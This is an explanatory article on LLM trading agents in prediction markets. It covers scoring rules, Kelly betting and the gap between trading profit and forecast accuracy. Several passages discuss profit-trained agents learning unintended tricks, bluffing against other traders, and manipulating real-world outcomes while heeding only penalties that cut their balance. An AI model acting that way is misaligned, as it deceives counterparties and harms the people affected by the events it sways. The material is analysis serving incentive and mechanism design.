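# Language-model agents trading on real-money prediction markets for profit

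## Event contracts, order books and automated traders

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts on future events, such as who will win an election, how hot it will be in Chicago tomorrow, or whether Bitcoin will end the hour higher than it began. The standard event contract pays $1 if the stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of roughly 60%. Organised betting on elections ran openly in New York from the 1880s to the 1940s, as Crane and Strumpf recount in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), and academic platforms later ran small prediction markets. Most trading now takes place on two much larger exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket.

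Programs place some of the orders on prediction markets. In a few of these programs, called language-model agents, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) does the research and chooses what to buy, with little or no human approval of each step. The owner of an agent usually wants it to make money, and values accurate forecasts only so far as they help it do that.

### One contract from listing to payout

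Kalshi listed a contract on a Donald Trump victory on October 4, 2024, a month before the election. Listing a contract opens an empty order book, where traders post standing offers to buy or sell, each with a price and a size. Suppose the highest offer to buy, the bid, is 57 cents and the lowest offer to sell, the ask, is 59 cents (invented numbers, but close to that October's prices). A trader who wants the contract immediately pays 59 cents and is the taker, and the trader who posted that offer is the maker. A more patient buyer could also become a maker by posting a bid at 58 cents, at the risk that nobody accepts it.

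The taker gains 41 cents if Trump wins and loses 59 cents if he does not, so the trade makes money on average only if his true chance of winning is above 59%. A fee of one cent per contract would raise that threshold to 60%. A large order costs more per contract because it uses up the cheapest offers and then fills at higher prices, which traders call price impact.

Every contract has a Yes side and a No side, which together always pay exactly $1. Buying No at 41 cents is therefore the same bet as selling Yes at 59 cents. New contracts are created when one trader will pay 59 cents for Yes and another will pay 41 cents for No, since together they put up the dollar that the winner will collect.

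A trader can take a profit before the election. If someone buys a Yes contract at 59 cents and the bid climbs to 70 cents a week later, they can sell it and keep 11 cents whoever wins. Or they can buy a No contract at 30 cents, which gives the same 11 cents because the pair cost 89 cents and is worth a dollar. Kalshi nets the two contracts against each other, and on Polymarket the holder can merge them back into a dollar. A trader can therefore make money on a contract while being wrong about the event, provided somebody pays more for it later.

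Traders who hold a contract to the end wait for settlement, when the exchange checks the contract's resolution source (a report, a sensor, a price feed or a vote) and pays the winning side. The wait can be long. The 2024 House race in California's 13th district was not called until December 3, four weeks after election day.

### Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi opened in July 2021, overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. Each contract's rules name in advance the source that Kalshi will use to resolve it, such as an official statistical release or a weather-service report. Kalshi knows who its customers are and was able to give Crane and Strumpf anonymised records that included traders' ages and home zip codes, but outsiders cannot see which account made which trade.

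Polymarket, which developed offshore, matches buyers with sellers on ordinary servers but settles completed trades on Polygon, a public blockchain, which is a shared ledger that anyone can read. In an example from Qin and Yang's *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), Alice's order to buy $100 of Yes fills against $60 from Bob and $40 from Carol. The ledger then shows two records, each with the time, price, amount and direction of the trade and the maker's and taker's addresses. Cancelled orders never reach the ledger. The addresses belong to "wallets", and *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) cautions that one person may run several wallets and several people may share one. Polymarket charged no fees until January 2026, when it introduced them for crypto contracts; sports followed in February and the other categories in March.

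Settlement on Polymarket's international exchange normally begins when someone proposes an outcome, which stands if nobody objects. A dispute can end in a vote by holders of a separate cryptocurrency token, UMA, who may themselves have bet on the outcome. Short-term contracts on crypto prices instead settle automatically using a price feed. Polymarket runs a separate platform for US customers.

### Grading a forecast

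Forecasters who don't trade are judged by a score rather than by profit. The most common is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and lower scores are better. Reporting 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 gives an expected score of 0.25. A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

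Under many reasonable-looking scoring rules, an honest forecast does not get the best expected score. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed an event had a 70% chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

Crane and Strumpf scored daily forecasts of the 2024 presidential race over its last month, with lower scores being better. Polymarket's prices averaged 0.166 and Kalshi's 0.185, while the poll-based models of FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist* scored 0.252, about what a forecaster would get for saying 50% every day. All thirty days share a single outcome, so the national ranking mostly reflects who gave Trump the better odds. The markets also beat those models in the seven battleground states, which is somewhat better evidence, though the states tend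 to swing together. Profit depends on the price a trader pays as well as on the forecast, so ranking forecasters by profit may give a different order.

### What the bots are, and how profit becomes their goal

A trading bot is any program that places orders automatically. Some bots follow fixed rules, such as buying Yes and No together whenever the pair costs less than a dollar, which is a form of arbitrage. Others use a statistical model to estimate the probability of an event from past data, and trade when the price is far enough from the estimate to cover costs. In a language-model bot, the model receives news, contract rules and prices as text and outputs an action, which ordinary code sends to the exchange as an order.

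Real systems mix fixed rules, statistical methods and language models. Jia and Sun (2027), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, built a system to study and copy successful Polymarket wallets. It selects candidates using fixed thresholds, including a win rate of at least 65% over 180 days, and a clustering algorithm groups them by trading habits. A language model, prompted into several roles including a sceptic, then explains individual trades. A separate part of the system handles copying, and the language model's conclusions do not authorise it. A system can therefore include a language model without being a language-model agent. In a commercial example, the asset manager Franklin Templeton feeds prediction-market data to what it calls an agentic analyst but takes no positions on events, according to Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*.

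Profit can become a bot's objective in three ways. The simplest is to prompt a language model to make as much money as it can. This does not change the model, so it pursues the goal with whatever habits and ethical limits it learned in earlier training.

Training can also reward profit directly. Developers run the agent many times in live markets or on replays of old ones, turn each gain or loss into a reward, and adjust the model so that actions that preceded gains become more likely. This reinforces lucky bets and unintended tricks as much as good forecasts, if they make money.

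Owners may also keep the bots that make money and switch off the rest. This selects for profitable behaviour even if no bot is told to seek profit or learns anything, but some bots will survive only by luck. Among a thousand bots that bet at random on ten even-money contracts, about one should win all ten. Jia and Sun ran simulations in which between 12.5% and 39.4% of the wallets their test identified as skilled traders were false discoveries when the test ignored that related bets win and lose together. Accounting for this dependence cut the rate to about half a percent. Judging bots by account balance alone is cruder than using either version of the test.

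### Who trades and who wins

Traders exchanged contracts with a face value of $123.6 billion in October 2026, a monthly record, according to figures from the investment firm a16z crypto cited in Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026) gives October volumes of $98 billion and $15 billion for the two exchanges. The larger figure is presumably Kalshi's, because the smaller one matches the $14.77 billion reported for Polymarket's US platform in EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026).

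These totals overstate the money at stake because they count contracts at face value, so a contract bought for five cents counts as a full dollar. Blockchain records also double-count some volume. Qin and Yang found $60.9 billion of nominal volume in Polymarket's first-generation records, and $28.6 billion after removing entries created by the platform's own routing.

Chernikova reports that sports contracts and "combos", which bundle several bets into one, made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%. Traders put $2.7 billion through contracts on the 2026 elections, compared with $8.5 billion in 2024, according to Radde's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026).

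Before fees, one trader's gain is another's loss. The best breakdown of who ends up on which side comes from Crane and Strumpf's Kalshi records for the 2024 election markets:

| Trades per account | Share of users | Share of dollar volume | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
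| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The top and bottom rows are easy to misread. Of the money that one-trade accounts put into the main presidential contracts, 73% was on Kamala Harris, who lost. If a few states had gone the other way, these accounts might have looked skilled. The return is profit divided by the total amount traded, so 1.5% is better than it sounds. A trader who turns over the same $1,000 fifty times at that rate makes $750.

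Evidence over longer periods shows a similar but less dramatic pattern. The American Prospect describes a study in which Kalshi's takers lost an average of 1.12% per trade and its makers gained the same amount. Takers had come out ahead before professional firms began supplying standing offers. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that takers had lost a net $583.5 million by mid-May 2026. It uses takers as a proxy for ordinary users, which is only roughly accurate because professionals who want to trade immediately are also takers.

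Jia and Sun found that 68.66% of 1.54 million Polymarket wallets had lost money and that the top 1% held 89.2% of the profits made by winning wallets. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) attributes 79.2% of trading to 1% of wallets, over a period that runs to August 2026.

The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Chernikova that institutions on these exchanges fall into three groups: market makers who mostly try to keep their books balanced, firms that take the other side of customers' combo bets, and traders who exploit small bettors' habits, such as overpaying for longshots. On Polymarket, the gains available from that last strategy have been small, which makes it better suited to automated traders than to people. In Qin and Yang's data, contracts trading at around 85 cents paid about one cent more than their price on average,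 and those at around five cents paid about a quarter of a cent less.

### How much of the trading is automated

Nobody has a good figure for how common automated traders are. An account that makes more than 5,000 trades in a month is very likely automated, but Crane and Strumpf, whose data do not identify bots, acknowledge that its owner might just be watching the market continuously.

*Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, an August 2026 study of suspected insiders on Polymarket by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, comes closest to counting automated traders. It sorted 12,355 wallets into types and labelled 760 of them, about 6%, as "Bots", meaning wallets that the Collective judged at least partly automated. That figure is a share of the wallets studied, not of all trading. The study covered only wallets that had staked at least $2,500 on a longshot, priced at 35 cents or less, by May 5,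 2026. A bot that makes thousands of small trades, or bets only on favourites, would not be in the sample.

In the study, suspected insiders took positions first around the US–Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, and bots and other high-volume wallets followed. This pattern is consistent with software that copies trades from the public ledger. The suspected insiders averaged returns of 132%, while the bots averaged a loss of 1%, according to the accompanying release, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. Yet bots and other high-volume wallets together took most of the profits. These findings can both be true if a minority of well-funded wallets win large sums while the typical one loses a little.

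It is unknown whether any of those 760 wallets used a language model. A Polymarket trade record contains only addresses, prices, amounts and times, so an order chosen by a language model looks the same as one from a simple script. A language-model agent's real-money trades can be identified only where its operator has disclosed which model runs which account.

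## When trading profit equals a forecasting score and when it does not

In a kind of prediction market that the economist Robin Hanson designed, a trader's profit is a proper score. Everyone trades with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and changes it after each trade, so even questions with very few traders can have a market. Kalshi and Polymarket use order books instead, and there a trader's profit can differ widely from the quality of their forecasts.

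### Hanson's market maker

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a scheme in which anyone can replace the current forecast with a new one. Once the outcome is known, they receive the score of their own forecast minus the score of the forecast they replaced. They can't change the score that is subtracted, so if the scoring rule is proper, they expect to make the most money by reporting what they believe.

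The logarithmic market scoring rule applies this to the log score, b ln r, where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred and b sets the size of the stakes. Higher is better, unlike with the Brier score. Traders don't need to think about scores, because the market maker can run the same scheme by selling ordinary event contracts. Let q_i be the number of contracts on outcome i that it has sold so far. It computes a cost function

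C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(q_i/b)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes, and charges C(q′) − C(q) for a trade that takes its sales from q to q′. The price of a contract on outcome i is the slope of this function,

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b).

Prices always add up to 1, and each price rises as people buy that contract.

Taking logarithms of the price formula and rearranging gives C(q) = q_i − b ln p_i. Suppose a trader moves the price of outcome i from p_i to r_i, and outcome i occurs. The trader's contracts pay q′_i − q_i dollars and cost C(q′) − C(q), which equals (q′_i − q_i) − b ln r_i + b ln p_i. The profit, payout minus cost, is b ln(r_i/p_i), which is the log score of the new price minus that of the old one.

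Take b = 1,000 and a price of 0.50. A trader who believes the event has a 60% chance buys until the price reaches 0.60. This takes about 405 contracts and costs $223, or 55 cents each on average. The trader makes $182 if the event happens and loses $223 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of 0.6 × 182 − 0.4 × 223 = $20. Stopping at 0.55 would have an expected profit of only $15, and going on to 0.70 an expected loss of $2. (The trader is now also $405 better off if the event happens than if it doesn't, which matters if they can influence it.)

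Each trader earns their own score minus the previous trader's, so the intermediate scores cancel and the traders' combined profit depends only on the first price, the last price and the outcome. The market's sponsor funds that profit. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) puts the sponsor's greatest possible loss at b ln n for n outcomes that start at equal prices, which is $693 in the example. The sponsor is in effect paying for a forecast, which is why every well-informed trader can expect to gain. An order book has no sponsor, so a trader can profit only if somebody else loses.

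### Betting at a fixed price

Hanson's market maker guarantees that honest forecasting pays because of how it moves its price. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that an order book lacks this guarantee because its price moves only as far as the standing offers allow.

Suppose plenty of Yes and No contracts are for sale at 50 cents each. A risk-neutral trader, who cares only about expected profit, would spend everything on Yes whether they believe the chance of Yes is 51% or 99%. At 49%, they would spend everything on No. Their trade shows only whether they think the chance is above or below 50%. An agent trained on expected profit in this market would gain nothing by learning to tell 51% from 99%.

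Betting everything is also a quick way to go broke. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, note that the probability of bankruptcy approaches 1 as such bets continue. The usual alternative is Kelly betting, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and so its long-run growth rate. With m for the market price and p for the trader's belief, a Kelly bettor who thinks Yes is underpriced stakes this fraction of their money:

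(p − m) / (1 − m)

A trader with $1,000 who believes an event has a 60% chance of happening stakes 20% of the money when the price is 50 cents. The $200 buys 400 contracts, leaving the trader with $1,200 if the event happens and $800 if it doesn't. In general, for a belief p and a price m, a Yes multiplies wealth by p/m and a No multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − m). The logarithm of wealth therefore changes by the trader's log score minus the market's. Here it changes by +0.182 if the event happens and −0.223 if it doesn't, which are the figures from Hanson's market divided by 1,000.

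Kelly betting thus restores the link between money and the log score, even at a fixed price. If the trader's belief is correct, the expected growth is

p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between belief and price, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the example it is about 2% per bet. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) shows that if the belief is wrong, growth equals the price's divergence from the truth minus the belief's, so a Kelly bettor's wealth grows in the long run only if the belief is closer to the truth than the price is.

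If everyone in a market bets this way and starts with the same amount, the richest traders are also those with the best log scores. But the traders with the most accurate beliefs can take a while to become the richest. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs, betting repeatedly on an event whose true chance was 50%. After the event happened in ten of the first 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those who believed the chance was about two-thirds.

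Many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, which gives some protection against overconfidence. This is the same as staking the full amount using a weighted average of one's own belief and the market price as the probability. A quarter-Kelly bettor who believes an event is 90% likely when the price is 50 cents bets the same amount as a full-Kelly bettor who believes it is 60% likely.

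### How a worse forecast can make more money

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) includes a table showing how different forecasters would do as Kelly bettors on an event with a true chance of 60% and a price of 50 cents. It compares one who predicts a 45% chance, one who predicts 90%, the market itself, and a perfect forecaster.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected profit per contract | Typical growth per Kelly bet |
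|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.2625 | −10¢ | −2.5% |
| 50% (the market) | 0.2500 | No trade | 0 |
| 60% (the truth) | 0.2400 | +10¢ | +2.0% |
| 90% | 0.3300 | +10¢ | −25% |

The forecaster who says 90% has the worst Brier score but makes as much per contract as the perfect forecaster. Profit per contract depends on which side of the price the forecast falls, and 90%, though much too high, is on the same side as the true probability. The forecaster who says 45% is closer to the true probability but buys No, which is overpriced.

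Whether the 90% forecaster makes money depends on how much they bet and whether one looks at the average or the typical result. Under the Kelly rule, they stake 80% of their money on each bet. Over ten such bets, $1,000 grows to an average of about $4,400. But a few very lucky runs account for most of that average, and a typical run, with six wins and four losses, ends with $54. An agent rewarded for average dollar profit could learn to bet like this, while a reward based on the logarithm of wealth would discourage it.

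Gu and colleagues study a gentler strategy, in which the trader buys contracts in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. For a Yes/No contract with true probability t, a trader who buys 2(p − m) contracts at a fixed price m expects a profit of

2(p − m)(t − m) = [(m − t)² − (p − t)²] + (p − m)².

The part in square brackets is the trader's advantage over the market in expected Brier score. The last term is the squared gap between forecast and price, which is never negative, so a forecaster with a better expected Brier score than the market makes money with this strategy, before costs. A forecaster with a worse score can also make money if the last term is large enough. This is the case for the 90% forecaster, whose bracketed part is −0.08 and last term is +0.16.

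Price impact reduces this profit. In Hanson's market, it exactly cancels the disagreement term, leaving only the difference in scores. The 405 contracts in the earlier example would have had an expected profit of about $41 at a flat price of 50 cents, but the rising price halved it. In a deep order book, the trader keeps more of the profit.

A forecaster who scores better than the market can still lose money with the wrong betting strategy. In another of Gu and colleagues' examples, three outcomes have true chances of 10%, 10% and 80%. The market prices imply 80%, 10% and 10%, and the forecaster gives 64%, 32% and 4%. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster has a slightly better Brier score. A Kelly bettor using that forecast still loses an average of 28 cents per dollar staked. This is because Kelly betting follows the log score, and the forecaster's log score is worse than the market's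 because it gave only 4% to the most likely outcome.

Real forecasts show a similar mismatch. Crane and Strumpf also calculated what a trader would have made in 2024 by using a poll-based model's forecasts to bet against Kalshi's prices. The trader would have lost money on the presidential contests. In 19 Senate races, Kalshi had better Brier scores than FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist*, yet the trader would have roughly broken even. In 24 House races, FiveThirtyEight had a better score than Kalshi, 0.192 against 0.241, and betting on its forecasts would have been profitable, but those markets drew less than $250,000 in total, which limited the possible profit.

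### Other ways profit and accuracy diverge

A forecaster can get a respectable Brier score by copying the market price, but a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to bet and so earns nothing. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small language models to match Polymarket's prices, reasoning that a price is a less noisy target than a yes-or-no outcome. One with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but even a model that matched them perfectly would never find a bet worth making.

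**Small improvements in forecasting may not cover trading costs.** In the earlier example of the Trump contract, a taker who paid the fee needed a true chance above 60% to expect a profit. A forecaster who knew the chance was 59.5% would beat the 58-cent midpoint between bid and ask on Brier score but have no profitable trade as a taker.

**Traders choose their markets.** Suppose a forecaster estimates probabilities for 100 contracts. On 90 of them, the price is exactly right and the forecaster is ten points off. On the other ten, the forecaster is right and the price is 20 points off. The forecaster's average Brier score is worse than the market's. If the forecaster bets on one contract in each market and pays three cents a contract in costs, the expected loss is $1. If the forecaster can tell where they have an edge and bets only on those ten, the expected profit is $1.70.

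Traders may sometimes be able to tell on which topics a model has an edge over the market. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) scored five language models on about 350 Polymarket questions. Four of the five beat the market's Brier score on crypto, but none did on geopolitics. A trader could avoid geopolitics questions, though the weakness might not last, since it was measured over only six rounds.

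Traders choose how much to bet on each question, so larger bets affect their profit more, whereas an average Brier score weights every question equally. A trader who wins nine $10 bets and loses one $1,000 bet has been right 90% of the time but has almost certainly lost money overall.

Traders can sell a position before the event. Someone who thinks a candidate has a 30% chance of winning might still buy at 40 cents because they expect a debate to push the price to 50. They are betting on what other traders will do, against their own forecast of the outcome. A score that compares forecasts with outcomes doesn't reward this kind of trade.

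### Bluffing

Traders who can trade again later have a reason to mislead others, even in Hanson's market. His argument for honesty assumes that traders ignore how today's trade affects their later profits. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009), which Hanson co-wrote, examines what happens when traders take that effect into account. It defines bluffing as betting against one's own information to deceive later traders and then profit from their mistakes.

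In their simplest example, Alice and Bob each privately see a coin flip, and a contract pays if both coins are heads. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Assume the coins are fair, the price starts at 0.25 and b is 1,000. If Alice has tails, she knows the contract is worthless and can immediately sell it down to zero, making $288.

Or she can buy until the price reaches 0.50, as she would if she had heads. This trade loses her $405. If Bob also has tails, he sells the contract down to zero and she cannot recover the money. If he has heads, he raises the price to 0.75, allowing for the possibility that she is bluffing. Alice then sells it down to zero, makes $1,386 on that trade and ends up $981 ahead. Bob is equally likely to have heads or tails, so the bluff also has an expected profit of $288.

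The two options are worth the same because Bob expects Alice to bluff one time in three when she has tails. If he expected it less often, he would trust her more and bluffing would earn her more. In equilibrium, she bluffs exactly that often, at least in this simplified game, where her only choices on the first trade are to be honest or to act as if she had heads.

Whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the traders' information relates to the outcome. Suppose traders are betting on whether a factory used good materials, and each knows whether their own purchase from it broke. These are separate clues to a fact that is already settled, and Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is then the only equilibrium. Each trader does best to use their clue before other traders' clues make it less valuable. In an election, each voter instead knows one of the votes that will decide the result.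 When independent pieces of information jointly determine the outcome like this, always trading honestly is not an equilibrium.

Sami, one of the co-authors, had reached similar conclusions in earlier work with Dimitrov. "It could happen quite widely that bluffing is profitable," he says in The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*. To discourage bluffing, they proposed charging people for later trades. The joint paper develops this into a market maker that shrinks the profits and losses on later trades, which makes it less attractive to mislead people early in order to profit later.

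*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) provides some evidence on whether language models bluff. In its experiment, groups of three agents received private clues about a company's profits and took turns trading under Hanson's rule. The agents were told in some prompts to maximise profit in the current round, and in others to maximise it over all rounds and consider how their trades would affect other traders' beliefs. The second prompt did not significantly change the accuracy of the final price. That alone does not show that the agents were honest, because the theory also predicts accurate final prices when traders are forward-looking.

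Galanis also compared the agents' public comments with their private notes. The agents usually said less in public, but this is only weak evidence of concealment, since a comment is usually shorter than the reasoning behind it. They also revealed more of their clues in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where rounds 3 and 6 came well before the end. Agents planning ahead would have withheld their clues until their own last trade. The eight models in the main experiment, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, were well below the frontier of late 2026, so stronger models may plan better.

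### Is profit a good test of forecasting?

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that trading profit is not equivalent to a forecasting score, because profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy. In their benchmark, agents submit sealed probabilities and never trade. Each agent's "Alpha Score" is the market's Brier score minus its own, so an agent that copies the market scores zero.

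Their argument is sound if the goal is to measure forecasting, but one of their examples needs a qualification. They say that an agent betting aggressively on near-certain events may show a profit without any predictive edge. At fair prices its expected profit is zero, so it would need a little luck. Ten independent bets at 95 cents, on events with a true 95% chance, all win about 60% of the time. They also describe Hanson's rule as the theoretical foundation of platforms such as Polymarket. If Polymarket used that rule, profit would be a much better measure of forecasting than they think, but it uses an order book, which does not tie profit to a forecasting score in the same way.

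The Alpha Score does not predict profit either. The forecaster who says 90% when the truth is 60% and the price is 50 cents has an expected Alpha of −0.08 and can still make money. Gu and colleagues describe the reverse on a leaderboard that turns AI forecasts into prediction-market trades, where every agent loses money even though several beat the market on standard proper scores. An owner who wants to know whether an agent will make money has to test its trading as well as its forecasts.

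Either test needs a lot of data. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best Alpha Score of the five models, at 0.0049, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were also slightly ahead of the market, but all three results could easily be due to chance. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that reliably detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 predictions, and an edge of 0.005 more than 5,500.

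## How a position creates a reason to change the outcome

A trader who can influence an event may profit by changing it as well as by forecasting it. Trying to change an event in order to win a bet on it is called outcome manipulation. For example, a software engineer who has bet that a product will ship late can work slowly. The temptation to do this depends largely on what the person or program stands to gain.

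### The trader's stake and the forecaster's

A trader who holds N Yes contracts and raises the event's probability by d gains N × d dollars on average, because each contract pays $1 if the event happens. With 10,000 contracts, an increase of five percentage points (d = 0.05) is worth $500. A trader who holds N No contracts gains the same amount by lowering the probability by d. The gain depends on the net position, so an arbitrage bot with equal numbers of Yes and No contracts gains nothing by changing the probability.

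A forecaster who doesn't trade might instead earn one minus the Brier score, or 1 − (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is the outcome (1 or 0). The forecaster then earns 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't, a difference of 2q − 1. Raising the event's probability by d after the report therefore changes the forecaster's expected earnings by (2q − 1)d. With d = 0.05, the gain is 0.03 for a report of 0.8 and zero for a report of 0.5.

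The table shows what a five-point increase is worth at three different prices, assuming that the forecaster reports the market price.

| | 5¢ | 50¢ | 80¢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10,000 Yes contracts | $500 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Trader's gain | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Trader's gain per dollar staked | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.06 |
| Forecaster's gain in score | −0.045 | 0 | +0.03 |

A trader wants whichever side they hold to win, so one who buys a long shot at 5 cents wants it to happen. A forecaster who gives the same event a 5% chance wants it not to happen, because forecasters always favour the outcome they called more likely. If a trader can raise the probability that a $1 contract pays out by d, their expected gain per dollar staked is d divided by the price, which for the same d is largest on long shots.

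The forecaster's stake can't exceed d times the value of a point of score. An employer would have to pay about $16,700 a point before the forecaster at 80% had as much to gain as the trader, whose stake grows with every contract they buy. Forecasters also tend to answer the questions they are given, whereas a trader can look for events that are easy to influence and bet on those.

### Proper scores leave the incentive in place

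A proper score rewards a forecaster for honestly reporting an event's probability, but it doesn't stop them from changing that probability. A forecaster who can influence the event before reporting has a reason to do so even when the probability is 50%. An honest report of probability p has an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 for a fair coin and 1 for a coin fixed in advance to land on either side.

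Traders in Hanson's market also have a stake in the outcome. In the earlier example, the trader who moved the price from 50 to 60 cents would be $405 better off if the event happened than if it didn't. Raising the event's probability by five percentage points would be worth about $20 to them, as much as they expected to earn from the forecast itself.

In Hanson's market, each trader earns their own score minus the previous trader's, and this also changes which outcome a forecaster favours. With the Brier-based reward, moving the forecast from m to q creates a stake of (2q − 1) − (2m − 1) = 2(q − m). Someone who raises a forecast from 5% to 10% therefore wants the event to happen, whereas someone scored only on their own 10% forecast would want it not to happen. The same formula applies to Foresight Arena's Alpha Score, so each agent has a stake in the outcome it considers more likely than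 the market does.

A forecaster's stake in the outcome disappears when two forecasters agree. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers an adviser whose predictions inform someone's decision. An adviser rewarded for accuracy gains by steering the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. Hudson shows that making several advisers compete in a zero-sum game removes this incentive. Traders on an exchange also compete in a zero-sum game, but they hold opposite positions, so their stakes remain.

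### When manipulation pays

For a trader who already holds N contracts, manipulation pays on average if

N × d > c + sF,

where c is the cost of influencing the event, s is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty. Someone who buys contracts in order to manipulate the event faces a harder test. If p is the original probability and a is the average price they pay, including fees, the whole plan makes money only if

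N × (p + d − a) > c + sF.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and a trader can raise it to 30%. The order book has 1,000 Yes contracts for sale at 11 cents, 2,000 at 15 cents and 3,000 at 22 cents, and the next offer is at 35 cents. The trader can buy the 6,000 contracts priced below 30 cents for $1,070. Their expected payout is $1,800, which leaves an expected profit of $730 before the costs of manipulation. If manipulation takes $100 of effort and carries a 5% chance of a $20,000 fine, its expected cost is $1,100, and the plan isn't worth carrying out.

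But a trader who had already bought the same 6,000 contracts for some other reason would gain 6,000 × 0.2 = $1,200 from the manipulation, which is more than $1,100. They have already spent the purchase money, whether or not they manipulate the outcome. An honest bet can therefore give a motive to cheat to someone who would never have bought the contracts for that purpose.

*Market Sabotage is Rare*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that sabotage for trading profit is usually not worth it. According to the post, it seems to succeed only for people who can trade with their own money, do the damage themselves and feel fairly safe from detection. Prediction markets typically have less money at stake than stock markets, so the post concludes that the risk is probably substantial only where an event is far easier to influence than a company's share price. Some contracts now cover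 events that are this easy to influence. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), for instance, finds that traders who manipulate settlement prices gain money at other traders' expense.

Penalties may also deter a bot less than a person. A person worries about prison and disgrace, but an agent whose training reward is its account balance learns to avoid only the penalties that reduce the balance. An agent trained in a live market could also learn that influencing events is profitable, which it can't learn from a replay of an old market because the outcome has already happened and the agent can't change it.

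### Paying forecasters without rewarding harm

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) show in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* that an organiser can reward forecasts without making harmful actions profitable, but that doing so can be expensive. In their model, the organiser prefers some outcomes to others, and the forecasters can affect how likely those outcomes are. They call a proper scoring rule "principal-aligned" if no forecaster can gain by making the organiser worse off.

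Let G(p) be the expected reward for honestly reporting a probability p. The score is aligned if G never falls as the organiser's expected benefit rises. Suppose a company wants a product to ship on time, and p is the chance that it does. With the Brier-based reward, G(p) = 1 − p + p², which has a slope of 2p − 1. The slope is negative when p is below 50%, so the forecaster can then raise its expected reward by lowering the chance of shipping on time.

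If the company adds a bonus of 1 to the reward whenever the product ships on time, the slope of the expected reward becomes 2p, which is never negative. The forecaster then can't gain by making a delay more likely. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so an honest report still maximizes the expected reward. Shi and colleagues prove that constant bonuses can align any proper score with bounded payments, as long as the harmful actions all shift the odds in broadly similar directions.

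The bonus has no effect in Hanson's market, where each trader's bonus cancels against the previous trader's. To keep the incentive, the organiser has to reward every forecaster separately. If each of n forecasters needs to gain at least c from careful work, an aligned mechanism may cost the organiser n × c, while an ordinary market scoring rule can cost as little as c. With 100 employees and $50 each, those costs would be $5,000 and $50. Shi and colleagues think that a company could afford the aligned mechanism for a limited number of staff but that open entry may be impractical because people would join just to collect the subsidy.

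In their model, someone who has manipulated the odds of an outcome still earns the most by reporting the new odds truthfully. However, the model rules out bluffing by letting each forecaster report only once. Kalshi and Polymarket are further from the aligned ideal, because every contract on their order books has a holder on each side, so someone always stands to profit from the outcome the public doesn't want.

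### Traders who push in opposite directions

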